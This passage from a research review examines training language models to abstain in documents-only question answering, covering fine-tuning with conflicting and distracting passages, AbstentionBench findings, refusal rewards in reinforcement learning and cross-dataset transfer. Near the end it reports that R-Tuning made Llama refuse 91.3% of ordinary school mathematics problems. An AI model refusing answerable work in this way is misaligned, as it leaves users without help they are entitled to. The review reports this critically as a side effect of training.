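Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*. They used supervised fine-tuning with labels based on the passages, as GRACE does. Each question appears in three contexts: with supporting passages, with both supporting and conflicting passages, and with only conflicting or distracting passages. The model learns to answer in the first two cases and abstain in the third.

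When trained on only the first two kinds of example, Qwen3-8B answered every test question whose supporting passages were missing. When trained on all three, it answered none of them, and its accuracy on supported questions stayed at 66.1%. Mistral 7B Instruct showed the same pattern, even though it had failed to learn abstention in the experiment by Joren and colleagues. This time, every context without support had a refusal as its target, the trainable adapter had a rank of 16 instead of 4, and training made six passes over the data.

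Li and colleagues also tested their own version of DTA, a preference-training method that favors abstention only when neither the model's knowledge nor the passages are enough to answer. It did much worse, answering every question that lacked supporting passages and getting only 33.7% of the supported questions right. However, DTA was not designed for a rule that allows answers only when the passages support them.

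The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only partly learned to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. It still answered 83.1% of the questions when only one supporting passage remained and the rest of the evidence was missing. It probably learned to check whether any supporting passage was present, not whether the evidence covered every step. Such a model might still answer a question that depends on Bong Joon-ho's birth year when the passage names him but omits the year.

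The choice of distractors mattered too. After training with passages from unrelated questions, the model still answered 66.6% of questions whose supporting passages were missing. Both results support training on related passages that don't fully support an answer, including some that contain part of the evidence.

### Does trained abstention last?

Chen and colleagues also warn that later training can erode abstention. The main evidence comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, unknown answers or missing details.

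One study compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from: a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek R1, and s1.1, which is based on Qwen2.5 32B. Reasoning training lowered correct abstention by an average of 24%, even on mathematics and science questions, although it made answers to answerable problems more accurate. Letting s1.1 reason for longer generally improved accuracy further but did not improve abstention, and sometimes made it worse.

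The reasoning often expressed uncertainty before the model gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that models can detect a problem and still not abstain. Developers training reasoning models therefore need to reward the final decision, because more reasoning alone may not change it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also measured abstention at successive stages of training, using the public checkpoints of Tülu 3. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention in most categories. The next stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for correct mathematics and for following checkable instructions, reduced it. For questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, the category closest to insufficient context in RAG, abstention had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the training data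 had too few examples of such questions.

This is good evidence that later training can undo abstention, but none of these models had received training like GRACE's. Nobody has reported how much of GRACE's behavior survives later reasoning training. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and developers of newer models may include unanswerable questions at every stage of training.

Adding unanswerable questions to later training can help some models learn to abstain. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), models received a reward of 1 for refusing an unanswerable mathematics problem and 0 for attempting it. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of unanswerable problems from 8% to 85%, while its accuracy on the MATH-500 test stayed at 72%. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 0% to 79%, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell by three points. But the refusal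 rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model rose only from 0% to 4%.

Abstention can also fail when the questions or passages change, even without further training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRACE on one dataset and tested it on another. The question counts show that the test set was HotpotQA, so the training set must have been QASPER. They report that the trained model generalized well and still outperformed the untrained one, but their figures give little support for this.

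| Search method for HotpotQA | Untrained | GRACE, trained on QASPER | GRACE, trained on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 75.2 | 75.1 | 78.9 |
| Word matching | 74.7 | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| Embeddings with a second ranking | 75.0 | 72.4 | 77.0 |

These are balanced accuracies. Training on QASPER gave essentially no benefit on HotpotQA, and with the third search method the model did worse than without training. That result is based on only 87 unanswerable questions, so it may be partly due to chance. Still, training on a public dataset may not transfer to a team's own documents, so the team would need to test it on them.

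TruthRL transferred better. Training Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG alone reduced its wrong answers from 50.7% to 24.9% on Natural Questions and from 49.0% to 14.9% on HotpotQA, and increased its correct answers on both. However, Wei and colleagues do not separate questions with sufficient context from those without, so these figures do not show whether the model answered when the context was sufficient and abstained when it was not, as a documents-only system should.

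Li and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-8B still abstained when the search method changed, but not when passages were insufficient in other ways. It answered only 0.1% of unsupported questions when the passages came from an embedding search instead of word matching, but 99.3% when they contained certain explicit negations instead of the needed support. Abstaining after failed searches therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain when the evidence has other gaps.

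Models seem to keep their general ability after reinforcement learning. On selected subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen3-4B scored 66.0% before GRACE training, 66.1% after training on HotpotQA and 67.6% after training on QASPER. TruthRL raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

Supervised training on the same CRAG questions did much more damage. R-Tuning made Llama abstain on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems, and it answered only 2.4% of them correctly. Fine-tuning on answers alone lowered accuracy to 16.3%, possibly because the model had learned to give short answers without working through the problem. These tests do not measure how well the models follow instructions or hold a conversation.
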